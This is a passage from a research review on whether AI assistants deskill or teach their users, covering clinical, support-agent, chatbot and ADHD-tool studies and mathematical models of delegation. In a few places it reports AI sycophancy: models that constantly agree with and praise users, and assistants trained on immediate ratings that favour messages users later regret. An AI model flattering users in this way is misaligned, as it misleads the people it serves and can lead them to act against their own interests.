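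Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect might fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), casts some doubt on this. It followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the rooms without it did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included the system's developers. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss.

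The evidence that AI made endoscopists worse is therefore weak. The concern still applies to an assistant that watches for things on someone's behalf, such as deadlines in their email. The person might stop checking, even if they still know how, and then miss a deadline when the assistant is unavailable.

### A year with an AI planning tool

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. The tool drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and staff can review and change it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

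Planning became 15 per cent faster and the plans were slightly better. But after a few months, some staff began to worry about their judgement, and one said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist, whose job is to design the plans, used to draw up three or four candidates by hand, but now often stopped after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and worse at planning by hand.

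The researchers have little evidence of this loss apart from what staff told them. During one workshop, they asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. The dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but the researchers call this exercise informal and don't report earlier times for the task. One dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the tool. That may be partly because the hospital was treating more patients now that planning was faster, so she could have struggled even if her skills hadn't changed.

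The study may also have influenced what people said. In one discussion, a remark about losing clinical instinct led others to describe near-misses that they had never connected with a loss of skill. They may have recognised a real problem or reinterpreted ordinary mistakes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding "a gradual erosion of expertise", but interviews without a comparison group cannot establish that.

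The study is better evidence of how professionals try to protect their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before seeing it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. An assistant could offer something similar to a person who wants to stay in practice. Before showing a finished appeal letter, it could ask what they think the main argument should be, and they would still get the letter that evening. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether such habits work, and most of the staff they studied had not adopted any.

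### Support agents during outages

Tsipursky contrasts the mathematics students with customer support agents, who had a better experience. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) compared agents who already had AI-suggested replies, which they could ignore, with colleagues who didn't have them yet.

Agents with the AI resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, but the gain varied widely between agents. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 per cent more. Agents with two months' experience and the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

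The assistant sometimes failed without warning, so the researchers could observe agents working without it, much as in an experiment that removes an aid, but after much longer use and in their real jobs. During these outages, agents were still more productive than they had been before the AI was introduced. The gain was largest among those who had used the AI most and followed its suggestions most closely. This is consistent with agents learning from the suggestions, although those who were keen to improve may also have followed them more closely. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones.

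A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar difference between stronger and weaker workers. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer ratings rose most for the support agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who had started with the highest. The paper does not establish whether agents gain or lose skill in the long run.

### Why some workers might learn and others lose skill

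Whether people learn from an assistant or lose skill to it may depend mainly on how much of the work they still do before they approve the result. Having the final say does not seem to be enough to prevent skill loss, because the endoscopists and the radiation staff had it too.

A support agent has to understand the customer's problem and choose whether to use a suggestion. Tsipursky notes that the agent then sees how the customer reacts, many times a day. New agents also see how a good colleague might handle each problem, much as students learn from worked solutions. The radiation staff, by contrast, received a whole plan at once, so the AI was in effect making most of the decisions. If the plan looked right, they could approve it without working out their own, and they might never see how a different plan would have turned out.

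Experience probably matters as much as the kind of help. New support agents had a lot to learn from the suggestions. The radiation staff and the Polish endoscopists already knew their jobs, so they had less to gain from the AI's example and more skill to lose. The most skilled support agents had the same problem, and they followed the suggestions more often over time even though this made their conversations slightly worse. These explanations remain guesses, because no study has compared suggestions with finished decisions for the same job and level of experience.

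An assistant that drafts appeal letters is closer to the radiation tool if the person just signs them. It is more like the support tool if the person compares two arguments, chooses one and later finds out whether the insurer accepted it. But an insurer may take weeks to reply, and most people write few appeals. The person with the brain injury, who will have to write such letters for years, has the most to gain from working this way, provided it doesn't exhaust them.

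### Learning in ordinary conversations

Work records show how well people perform, but usually not what they and the AI said to each other. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of learning in 128,569 public chatbot conversations about coding and writing, labelling each user message by how much thinking it showed. About 32 per cent showed some mental effort, such as following up on an answer or applying it. Only 4.9 per cent were "constructive", meaning the user tested, revised or added to an idea.

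They also labelled the chatbot's replies. A reply counted as scaffolding if it responded to the user's difficulty and left them something to do, for instance by breaking the task into steps, explaining the reasons for an answer, giving feedback on an attempt or offering a hint. By this definition, 31.7 per cent of replies were scaffolding. The definition is broader than Pea's, which requires the help to be withdrawn over time.

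Users were more likely to write constructive messages in conversations that contained scaffolding. The difference ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points across the six sets of conversations, and some of it remained after the researchers controlled for the type of task and whether the user had said they wanted to learn. Users were also more likely to write a constructive message straight after a scaffolding reply than after other replies.

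This doesn't show that scaffolding makes people think. Engagement also seems to lead to scaffolding, because users who were already engaged were more likely to get a scaffolding reply. Feedback had the strongest link with constructive messages across whole conversations, but a chatbot can only give feedback to someone who has shown it an attempt. Explanations are more interesting because constructive messages were more common after them even when the user's previous message had been passive.

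Conversations in which the chatbot asked questions had about as many constructive messages as other conversations with scaffolding, or fewer. So an assistant can't assume that asking a question will get someone to think. A question may need only a short answer, while an explanation gives the person something to disagree with.

Constructive messages were much rarer in conversations about writing (1.5 to 5.2 per cent) than in those about coding (5.4 to 15.2 per cent). Users have to deal with the error message when code fails, but a weak letter looks finished. In writing conversations, users were more constructive when the chatbot gave them an example to adapt and less constructive when it gave step-by-step instructions. This fits the earlier evidence that a complete letter can be a good starting point for a student who then works with it.

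Chen and colleagues did not measure whether users learned anything. They could not follow individuals over time or see what they did after closing the chat. Their data therefore can't show whether someone who asked for a letter later rewrote it by hand, or whether someone who discussed every paragraph remembered the discussion a week later.

### Handing over personal decisions

Other researchers have searched conversations for signs of harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They had versions of Claude rate the conversations so that they didn't have to read users' messages. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

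Sharma and colleagues were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered if they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to avoid one of these. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, someone whose assistant writes all their insurance appeals has lost nothing important, provided the letters say what the person wants to say.

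The researchers usually couldn't tell whether a conversation had harmed anyone, so they mostly rated its potential for harm. Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

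In some conversations, people asked the AI for the exact words to send to a partner or relative, sent them and came back for the next message. A few later said they regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them. Clear signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, but this is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message may not return to say so. An assistant therefore has more reason to ask what the person wants to say when drafting a message to end a relationship than when drafting one to an insurer.

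Sharma and colleagues also looked for people who depended on the AI to function. In the most severe cases, people consulted it before almost everything they did. The summary of these cases includes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and a question about whether to shower or eat first. These sound like problems with executive function, although the researchers did not know whether anyone had a diagnosis.

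Such dependence was associated with a greater potential for disempowerment, but the researchers don't treat it as harmful in itself. Someone who can't get through the day without an assistant may have managed before they had it, or they may have been missing meals and appointments for years. A single conversation doesn't show which. Some of these people also avoided other sources of support and became distressed about message limits. This avoidance and distress are a better reason for concern than the number of questions they asked, because they suggest these people had nothing to fall back on if the assistant became unavailable.

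Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical. Still, the pattern is a problem for developers who train assistants on immediate ratings, because someone may be delighted with a message in the evening and regret sending it the next day. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may also be higher because some people simply want to defer to the AI.

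### What people report about their own effort

Surveys cover more kinds of work than any of these studies, but they rely on self-reports. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) also relied on self-reports, from 299 students.

This kind of correlation doesn't show that trusting AI makes people think less. People who dislike checking details may be quicker to trust it, and people may reasonably trust it more on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations, and randomly assigning some of them to use AI would help more.

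Self-reported effort is also a poor measure of skill. People often use an assistant to reduce effort, and someone who puts less thought into a routine email may put more into the report they write afterwards. People can also be wrong about how much they have learned, as the students in the Turkish mathematics experiment were. To find out whether someone can still write a good report alone, an employer would have to ask them to write one without AI and compare it with their earlier work.

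## What people with ADHD report and what tools built for them have shown

Self-reports are more useful for finding out where a task goes wrong, which for many people with ADHD is before they begin. For *Not Just Me and My To-Do List*, Chen, Meng and Nie (2026) interviewed 22 adults; 16 had a clinical diagnosis of ADHD and six strongly believed they had it. Almost all had great difficulty starting tasks, even ones as simple as brushing their teeth or sending a short message, though they knew how to do them and wanted to.

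An academic with ADHD describes in Inside Higher Ed having the same trouble with abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers. The author has written many abstracts but still gets stuck. Asking ChatGPT how to write one produces an outline, which gives the author something to start from and return to after a distraction. The outline helps even though it contains little that the author doesn't already know.

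This makes it hard to choose between doing a task for someone with ADHD and teaching them to do it. A lesson may explain what they already know, but doing the task for them removes a chance to practise starting, ordering the steps and coming back after a break. The psychologist Russell Barkley thinks teaching is the wrong remedy. In his lecture slides *Executive Functioning, Self-Regulation, and ADHD* (2018), he describes ADHD as a problem with "doing what you know, not knowing what to do", and concludes that help has to reach people where and when they need to act.

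Barkley's distinction is probably too sharp. Planning involves skills that some people with ADHD lack, such as judging how long a task will take. Some of the people who spoke to Chen, Meng and Nie based their plans on rare days of intense concentration and couldn't keep to them on ordinary days. More planning doesn't always help, because it can become a way of avoiding the work. One person sometimes spent longer organising a to-do app than doing the task.

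Reminders also have limits. One participant soon stopped noticing reminders that nobody else saw, so they shared a calendar with a roommate. Reminders work well for people who would otherwise forget, like many in the NeuroPage trials, but do less for someone who remembers the task and still can't begin. Another participant hoped for a system that would contact them first, since opening an app is one more thing to start.

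Without an assistant, these people often depend on other people or on deadline pressure. One relied on a friend's phone calls to get out of bed. Others worked alongside another person, a practice called body doubling, or waited for the panic before a deadline, which most found exhausting. When Chen, Meng and Nie showed 13 ideas for AI support to another 20 adults with ADHD, one person liked the idea of an AI "body double" for when no human was available. Several liked the idea of setting both an ambitious and a minimum goal for the day, although some feared that too much flexibility would reduce their motivation. They were reacting to descriptions, so they might have felt differently after using the tools for a month.

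### What students wanted from an AI

In *Scaffolding Metacognition with GenAI*, Zhu, Yu and Luo (2026) asked 20 university students with ADHD to design the help they would want. The students were all Chinese and aged 19 to 24, and all had medical evidence of their diagnosis. In online sessions lasting 70 to 100 minutes, each student described how they managed their coursework, picked one or two problems and sketched a solution on a shared whiteboard. The researchers then showed the ideas to five ADHD coaches and intervention specialists, whose experience ranged from three months to more than four years.

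| Problem | What students wanted the AI to do | What the experts suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scattered across emails, chats and course pages | Collect them in one list | Prompt students to add tasks, because they may forget the feature exists |
| Misjudging how long work takes | Estimate the time, partly from past performance | Add spare time, so that the task feels easier to start |
| Not knowing what to do first | Suggest an order that the student can change | Begin with something enjoyable |
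| Large, vague assignments | Help break them into steps and show only a few at once | Make each step a concrete action |
| Plans that fall apart | Suggest what to skip or simplify | Offer alternatives, because students often see only one way to proceed |
| Anxiety and drifting attention | Act as a study companion | Give specific praise and avoid punishment |

The last suggestion was a response to a student who wanted a character from a romance game to say something affectionate when they kept to their plan, and to ignore them all night when they didn't. The experts liked the reward but thought the punishment would make the student avoid the task even more.

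Students were happy to hand over clerical work. One wanted to press on a chat message and have the AI add the task to a list. They were more protective of decisions and did not want the AI to break down their assignments for them, partly because it wouldn't know enough about their situation and partly because they wanted to stay in control. One suggested that the AI ask which people, resources and earlier steps a project required, then let the student define the actions. Another wanted it to rate a task's importance at five stars so they could argue for four, because arguing would make them think.

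An assistant could follow this division by giving different amounts of help with different parts of one task. For an insurance appeal, it might find the deadline and the policy number without asking, but ask the person which argument they want to make.

The study probably understates how much students want AI to do tasks for them, because Zhu and colleagues left out ideas they considered irrelevant to metacognition (being aware of one's own thinking and managing it), such as having an AI summarise the reading. They conclude that AI should promote reflection rather than automate tasks, but several of the students' own ideas were for automation. Those ideas were sensible, since a task like copying deadlines out of a group chat does little to build other skills.

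The experts warned about dependence, and one complained that current models constantly agree with users and praise them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a student who wants to spend hours perfecting a creative project just before an exam. An agreeable assistant might help with the project and never mention the exam. An assistant that only asks encouraging questions could make the same mistake, so this danger is different from doing too much of the work.

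### Tether, an assistant for software engineers

*Tether* (Shah, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2025) describes a desktop assistant that researchers at the University of Calgary and several other universities built for software engineers with ADHD. The assistant tracks which window is open and how long the computer has been idle, and sends an encouraging notification when the user seems to have lost focus. Users can also ask its chatbot for a small next step or help with feeling overwhelmed, and they earn points and badges for staying focused.

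The researchers tried this version themselves and compared its features with those of ten other tools, but they had not yet tested it with software engineers who have ADHD. The comparison shows that Tether has more features than the other tools, but it doesn't show whether the features help. The researchers also hoped to add a camera and a microphone to better distinguish someone who is thinking from someone who has stopped working.

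Tether 2.0, which Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) present in *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD*, covers a whole piece of work in four modes:

- Planner asks about the goal and then produces a checklist of small tasks with time limits.
- Builder explains concepts and provides example code with comments.
- Detective helps find errors, either by asking questions or by suggesting a fix directly.
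- Reviewer helps with testing, documentation and anything else that remains before the work is finished.

The modes share one conversation history, so someone who returns after an interruption can get a recap of where they were and a suggested next step.

The researchers had trouble recruiting software engineers with ADHD, so they widened the evaluation to people with relevant expertise. Sixteen people, only two of whom said they had ADHD, watched a demonstration video and answered a survey. Most were researchers in software engineering, psychology and computing.

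| What the raters judged | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Help with breaking down large tasks | 4.00 |
| Help with starting | 3.81 |
| Help with feeling less overwhelmed | 3.75 |
| Help with returning after a distraction | 3.63 |
| Help with sustained focus | 3.31 |
| Help with finishing tasks | 3.31 |
| Risk that the tool becomes distracting | 3.19 |
| Likelihood that engineers with ADHD would adopt it | 3.13 |

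The raters expected more help with starting than with keeping going. This is plausible, because a short conversation can turn a vague project into a list, but the engineer then has to work through the list for days. Small differences in the table mean little. The gap between the last two rows, for example, is one extra point from one person.

Several raters also worried about less experienced programmers. One thought they might accept Tether's suggestions and ask senior colleagues for help less often. Another pointed out that Tether is one more app to be distracted by.

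One software engineer with ADHD used Tether 2.0 for about two weeks and then gave a 25-minute interview. He said that it helped him notice when he was distracted and that its notifications pushed him back to work. He was more positive than the raters about its help with finishing tasks. He considered the planner the most valuable part, but said "a planner like this could help me a lot", which leaves it unclear how much it had already helped. His experience suggests the tool is usable and worth testing further, but it can't show whether he finished more work than he would have without it.

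### What these studies did not measure

These studies can identify problems that designers have missed and help that people might accept. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that students often struggled before they began setting priorities because they couldn't work out what all their tasks were. But none of the researchers randomly assigned people with ADHD or autism to an AI planning aid and then measured how they managed without it. The studies don't show whether an assistant helps people get more done or makes them better or worse at planning alone.

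Some related work has different aims. In *Automated Outcome Feedback vs Chatbot Process Scaffolding Across ADHD Status*, Brann, Blau and Sidi compare telling people only whether an answer is right with having a chatbot guide their problem solving. The problems are verbal analogies, so participants don't have to plan a day or remember to start a task. In *Applying Stimulated Recall Interviewing*, Li (2026) interviews engineering students with ADHD about how they use AI for their courses, helping them recall what they did and thought.

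A trial that relies on laboratory tests could also miss a real benefit. According to Barkley, at most half of people with ADHD do badly enough on tests of executive function to count as impaired. On questionnaires about everyday life, 86 to 98 per cent of adults referred to clinics count as impaired. Barkley, who has published such a questionnaire, takes this as a reason to prefer them. But they cover much the same difficulties that doctors use to diagnose ADHD, so some of their agreement with the diagnosis comes from that overlap.

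### Lasting support or lost practice

Clinicians, coaches and users disagree about how much people with ADHD should rely on outside support. Most of their claims about AI are opinions based on their work or their own lives.

Barkley recommends "prosthetic environments" that make up for poor executive function with lists, visible time limits, smaller steps and more frequent rewards, often combined with medication. He thinks the benefits of behavioural treatment don't last once the cues and rewards are gone, so people need to keep these supports. Similarly, people keep wearing glasses because glasses help them see without repairing their eyes.

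In Psychotherapy Networker's *A Critical Accommodation for ADHD Clinicians*, the therapist Ted Faneuff makes a similar case for the AI that helps him write his session notes. He has ADHD and finds therapy sessions absorbing, but he used to freeze when faced with a month of unwritten notes. He now finishes his notes after the last session on most evenings. He compares the AI to a screen reader or a standing desk, which other therapists can use without anyone questioning their commitment. Faneuff has also worked for mental health technology companies and helped develop AI tools for clinicians, so he has a stake in them. Moore (2025), in *Executive Dysfunction by Design*, likewise draws on personal experience of ADHD to describe chatbots as effective assistive technology.

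Other people worry that such support stops coping skills from forming. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Live Better with ADHD*, an article for the American ADHD organisation CHADD, Sophos (2024) warns that relying on AI too much might prevent people from learning organisation and time management. The article quotes the executive function coach Yulia Rafailova, who fears that letting AI think for us may weaken skills we develop through our own effort, especially if we start young. Rafailova also praises AI for reducing the load on working memory, and the article recommends it for drafting emails and planning the day. In *AI as Scaffolding for Frontal Lobe Dysfunction for Student with ADHD*, Ball and Tilak (2026) propose Google's NotebookLM as a study aid but worry that a student might use it to avoid thinking.

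Using AI can itself become a distraction. The blog post *ai inverts adhd* compares it to a slot machine that often produces finished work, which makes it harder to stop using. The counsellor Andrew Waller-DeLaRosa, in *AI ADHD Slides*, admits to endlessly refining things with AI instead of acting. This resembles the elaborate to-do lists that Chen, Meng and Nie heard about, except that an AI can always offer another suggestion.

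The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If an AI assistant writes the letter tonight, the adult with ADHD loses hardly any practice, because they probably wouldn't have written it anyway. But they may never get better at starting if someone else always takes over at that point. It is uncertain whether they would get better by struggling alone, especially since general executive function exercises have mostly failed to carry over to other tasks. Barkley thinks rehearsing an action until it becomes automatic might help, but says this is largely untested in ADHD.

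Finished work also takes effort to check. *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (2026) studied people with ADHD who learn from videos. Five participants used AI to turn content into summaries or notes, and nine were hesitant to use it, partly because they doubted its accuracy. Checking AI output takes sustained attention, so someone who asks for a finished letter because they can't concentrate may also be unable to concentrate on reading it. An assistant could point out to them the two or three facts they most need to confirm.

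The counsellor Emily Kircher-Morris (2025), in *The Accommodation Paradox*, suggests changing who controls the support instead of removing it. Kircher-Morris describes a teacher who reminds a pupil every few minutes to stay on task, and another who teaches a pupil to estimate how long work will take and use a visual timer. Both pupils get help, but the second can eventually manage the support without the teacher. Kircher-Morris treats time management as something people can learn, which Barkley would accept only in part. The approach still allows adults to use apps and timers for life, as Kircher-Morris says successful adults with ADHD do.

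People can also ask an AI for less than a finished product. *AI for ADHD*, by the coaching business Life Skills Advocate, offers a prompt that asks for only the first physical action, in one short sentence. For the appeal, that might be to find the insurer's refusal and underline the reason. Two weeks before the deadline, this could be all the adult with ADHD needs, since they can write the rest. On the last evening it would be risky, because opening the refusal hasn't been enough to get them writing so far.

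## Mathematical models of skill when tasks are delegated

Practising a task without an AI assistant often means doing it worse now to do it better later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast the person learns and forgets, and on how often they will have to do the task without the assistant. Researchers have rarely measured all of these in the same people, but a mathematical model can show which matter most.

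### A small worked example

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Skill is a person's chance of succeeding at a task alone, and it starts at 0.5. Each practised task closes 10 per cent of the gap between their skill and 1, so the first raises it to 0.55 and the second to 0.595. Each delegated task removes 5 per cent of their skill, so delegating the first task instead lowers it from 0.5 to 0.475. The assistant succeeds 90 per cent of the time, whoever is using it.

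Someone who delegates ten tasks can expect 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 successes. Someone who practises has a chance of 0.5 on the first task and 0.81 on the tenth, and the ten chances add up to 6.7:

successes from practising = 10 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 = 6.74

skill after practising = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.83

skill after delegating = 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.30

Practising therefore results in 9.00 − 6.74 = 2.26 fewer successes. Suppose the assistant is then no longer available and both people's skill stays the same. On each later task, the chance of success is 0.83 − 0.30 = 0.53 higher for the person who practised. That person makes up the shortfall after 2.26 ÷ 0.53, or about 4.3, later tasks.

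The answer depends heavily on how fast the person learns. If each practised task closes only 2 per cent of the gap, practice costs more and gains less:

| | Delegating | Practising, 10% of gap | Practising, 2% of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in ten tasks | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Skill afterwards | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Successes given up by practising | – | 2.26 | 3.57 |
| Gain on each later task done alone | – | 0.53 | 0.29 |
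| Later tasks needed to break even | – | 4.3 | 12 |

A finished letter is worth nothing to the student, so the student loses nothing by practising. Practising is the better choice if the student will later have to write even one letter alone, perhaps in an exam.

The adult with ADHD can already write letters, so "skill" here has to mean the ability to get the appeal sent by midnight. If their chance of doing that alone is 0.2, trying alone instead of delegating lowers the chance of success on this appeal by 0.7. Trying alone would raise their skill to 0.28, while delegating would lower it to 0.19, so practice would break even after about eight later appeals without an assistant (0.7 ÷ 0.09). Someone who files one appeal a decade would not file enough to break even. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a night of failing to start teaches as much as a night of writing.

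The person with the brain injury will write enough letters for practice to be worthwhile, but only if they have to write some of them alone. If the assistant is unavailable for one letter in ten, they need about 43 letters to break even at the faster learning rate and 122 at the slower one. The calculation ignores how tiring practice is. A therapist could help them try a few letters and see whether they are learning quickly enough to continue.

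### When reliance changes with performance

In the small model, people decide in advance whether to delegate. In practice, someone who gets a good letter from an assistant is more likely to ask for another. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model skill and reliance together. They write θ for a person's skill, p for the share of tasks the person delegates and θₐ for the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1. Performance loss is the squared distance from perfect skill, such as (1 − θ)² for work the person does alone. Skill and reliance then change over time as follows:

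rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the skill a person gains from the tasks they still do, and Δpθ is the skill they lose by delegating the rest, which grows with Δ. In the second, people delegate more when the AI's loss is smaller than their own and less when it is larger, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors in front of the brackets keep p and θ between 0 and 1.

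These equations create a feedback loop. A person who delegates gets less practice, so their skill falls behind, the AI looks better by comparison and they delegate more. The loop can also run the other way, because someone who becomes better than the AI delegates less and gets more practice. Over time, people end up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two people who start out almost alike can end up far apart, which is what "path dependence" in the title means.

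In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the default values of Δ = 2 and κ = 3, suppose a person with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30 per cent of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. The person's skill first rises to about 0.43, so an early test of unaided performance would show improvement. But the share of tasks they delegate also grows, and once it reaches about 40 per cent, their skill begins a long fall towards zero.

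If the same person always delegated 30 per cent, their skill would settle at 0.54. With a fixed share, the model has only one stable outcome, because good results from the AI no longer lead to more delegation. Someone who wants to keep a skill might therefore do better to follow a rule, such as writing seven of every ten letters themselves, than to decide each time.

Theorem 3.5 in the paper covers anyone who starts with less skill than the AI and delegates some of their work. At first, they perform better than they would have without AI, because the more skilled AI does part of the work. In the example, their average loss starts at 0.327 instead of 0.36. But after some later point, they always perform worse than they would have without AI.

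A person working without AI keeps improving and eventually becomes more skilled than the AI. From then on, all of their work is better than it would have been if they had used AI. The AI would have done the delegated tasks less well than they now can, and they would have done the rest less well because they had practised less. This gap shrinks towards zero if the AI user eventually reaches full skill, but it is permanent if they end up delegating everything.

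The theorem assumes that people who practise alone eventually become perfect. In the small model, a person must practise 16 tasks to overtake an assistant that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 38 to overtake one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If practice stops helping before then, they never overtake it and the argument fails. Current assistants already write many everyday letters better than most of their users ever will.

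The permanent gap also can't exceed the AI's own loss, which is 0.25 for an AI with a skill of 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with a skill of 0.9. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable AI puts more starting points on the low-skill side of the boundary. A better assistant is therefore more likely to leave people without the skill, but they lose less as long as they have the assistant.

Skill falls to zero partly because the model assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's work. In a variation where they do learn from it, skill under full delegation settles at a positive level. If people learn from the AI as strongly as they forget, that level is half the AI's skill.

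People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that tasks can feel shorter with AI because they take less effort. Huang and Vishnoi find that overestimating the AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. But their reliance equation fits the adult with ADHD poorly, because that person delegates when they can't get started, not when they think the assistant writes better.

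### When someone else decides

At work, a manager often decides how much people use AI. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who knows that AI will erode a worker's skill and weighs this against higher output now. Their equation for output is:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill. Part of the AI's contribution is the same for everyone (α), and part depends on the worker's skill (β). The last term (γ) reflects diminishing returns, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards the worker's full potential multiplied by 1 − u, so someone who uses AI at half intensity ends up with half their potential skill.

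The decision-maker adds up all future output, giving less weight to later years. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 10 per cent a year for a worker planning a ten-year career and 33 per cent for a manager who expects to stay three years. The table shows the results of their equations for a worker who starts at a full potential of 1, with α, β and γ all set to 1 and a learning and forgetting rate of 0.3 a year.

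| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of AI use | 0 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Skill in the long run | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value to the worker | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

Even a worker who decides for themselves eventually produces slightly less than before the firm adopted AI. They accept this knowingly, because output stays above its old level for almost seven years and the later loss is small. When the manager decides, output falls below its old level after about four and a half years, by which time the manager expects to have left. The worker is then worse off overall than if the firm had never adopted AI, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap.

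A worker who makes the decision and takes all the downsides into account can't fall into the trap, because they could always choose not to use AI. The trap requires a decision-maker whose interests differ from the worker's in one of two ways. A manager may care much less than the worker about later years, as in the table, but this creates a trap only if the difference is large enough and the tool lowers output in the long run. Or the worker may value the skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to change jobs or enjoying the work. If they value it enough, the trap appears even when the manager and the worker care equally about the future.

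*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations. It argues that the manager isn't making a mistake, because every figure the manager sees improves and the loss doesn't appear in any account.

Someone using an assistant at home makes their own decisions, so on this model they are safe if they give enough weight to the future. But the developer chooses what the assistant does by default, and if the developer trains it on immediate ratings, those defaults may resemble the impatient manager's choices. This risk is greater for the student than for the adult with ADHD, who would choose to have the letter finished tonight anyway.

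Caosun and Aral also show that when AI helps the least skilled workers most, beginners can lose all their skill while experienced colleagues reach their full potential. The customer support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study are a counterexample. The least skilled gained most from the AI, but agents kept part of the gain during AI outages. Caosun and Aral suggest using outages to test whether heavy users have become worse at working alone. They acknowledge that their model assumes AI always reduces learning, so it doesn't apply to tools that teach, as the support agents' AI seems to have done through its suggested replies.

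### Shared knowledge

Delegation can also affect people who never use the assistant. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model decisions that require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work on their own problem also add a little to general knowledge, for instance by posting online which argument persuaded their insurer. AI advice about their situation gives them less reason to make that effort, and general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. General knowledge can collapse entirely if a 1 per cent fall in the benefit of effort reduces effort by more than 4 per cent. In that case, if AI accuracy is above a certain level, general knowledge collapses however much of it there was at the start. If effort is less responsive, better AI reduces general knowledge without causing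 a collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that summaries often omit this condition on responsiveness. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people want, and argues that adding these would change its results on stability. The policy in the MIT Stone Center summary, a temporary ban on such AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy, would be drastic because nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to rewards, which the model's results depend on.

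### Do people learn and forget this fast?

The small model removes 5 per cent of remaining skill with each delegated task, so skill halves after about 14 tasks. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. The small model matches the accuracy figure for someone who delegates about two tasks a month. For someone who delegates two a day, it predicts that skill would halve in a week, which is hard to believe. Forgetting depends on time as well as on the number of tasks delegated.

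Skill at rare tasks is also harder to maintain than the small model suggests. If gains halve every six and a half months, someone who practises on one appeal a year has just over a quarter of the gain left by the next one. Other skills last longer. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners still had 60 to 76 per cent of their improvement after a year, depending on the measure. People forget some of what they practised even if they never use an assistant, so the model overstates the benefit of practice by holding skill fixed after the tenth task.

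Delegating may not reduce skill at all. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. If skill stays at 0.5 after delegating in the small model, practice breaks even after 6.9 later tasks instead of 4.3. At the slower learning rate, it breaks even after 39 tasks instead of 12. The rate of forgetting therefore matters most for people who learn slowly.

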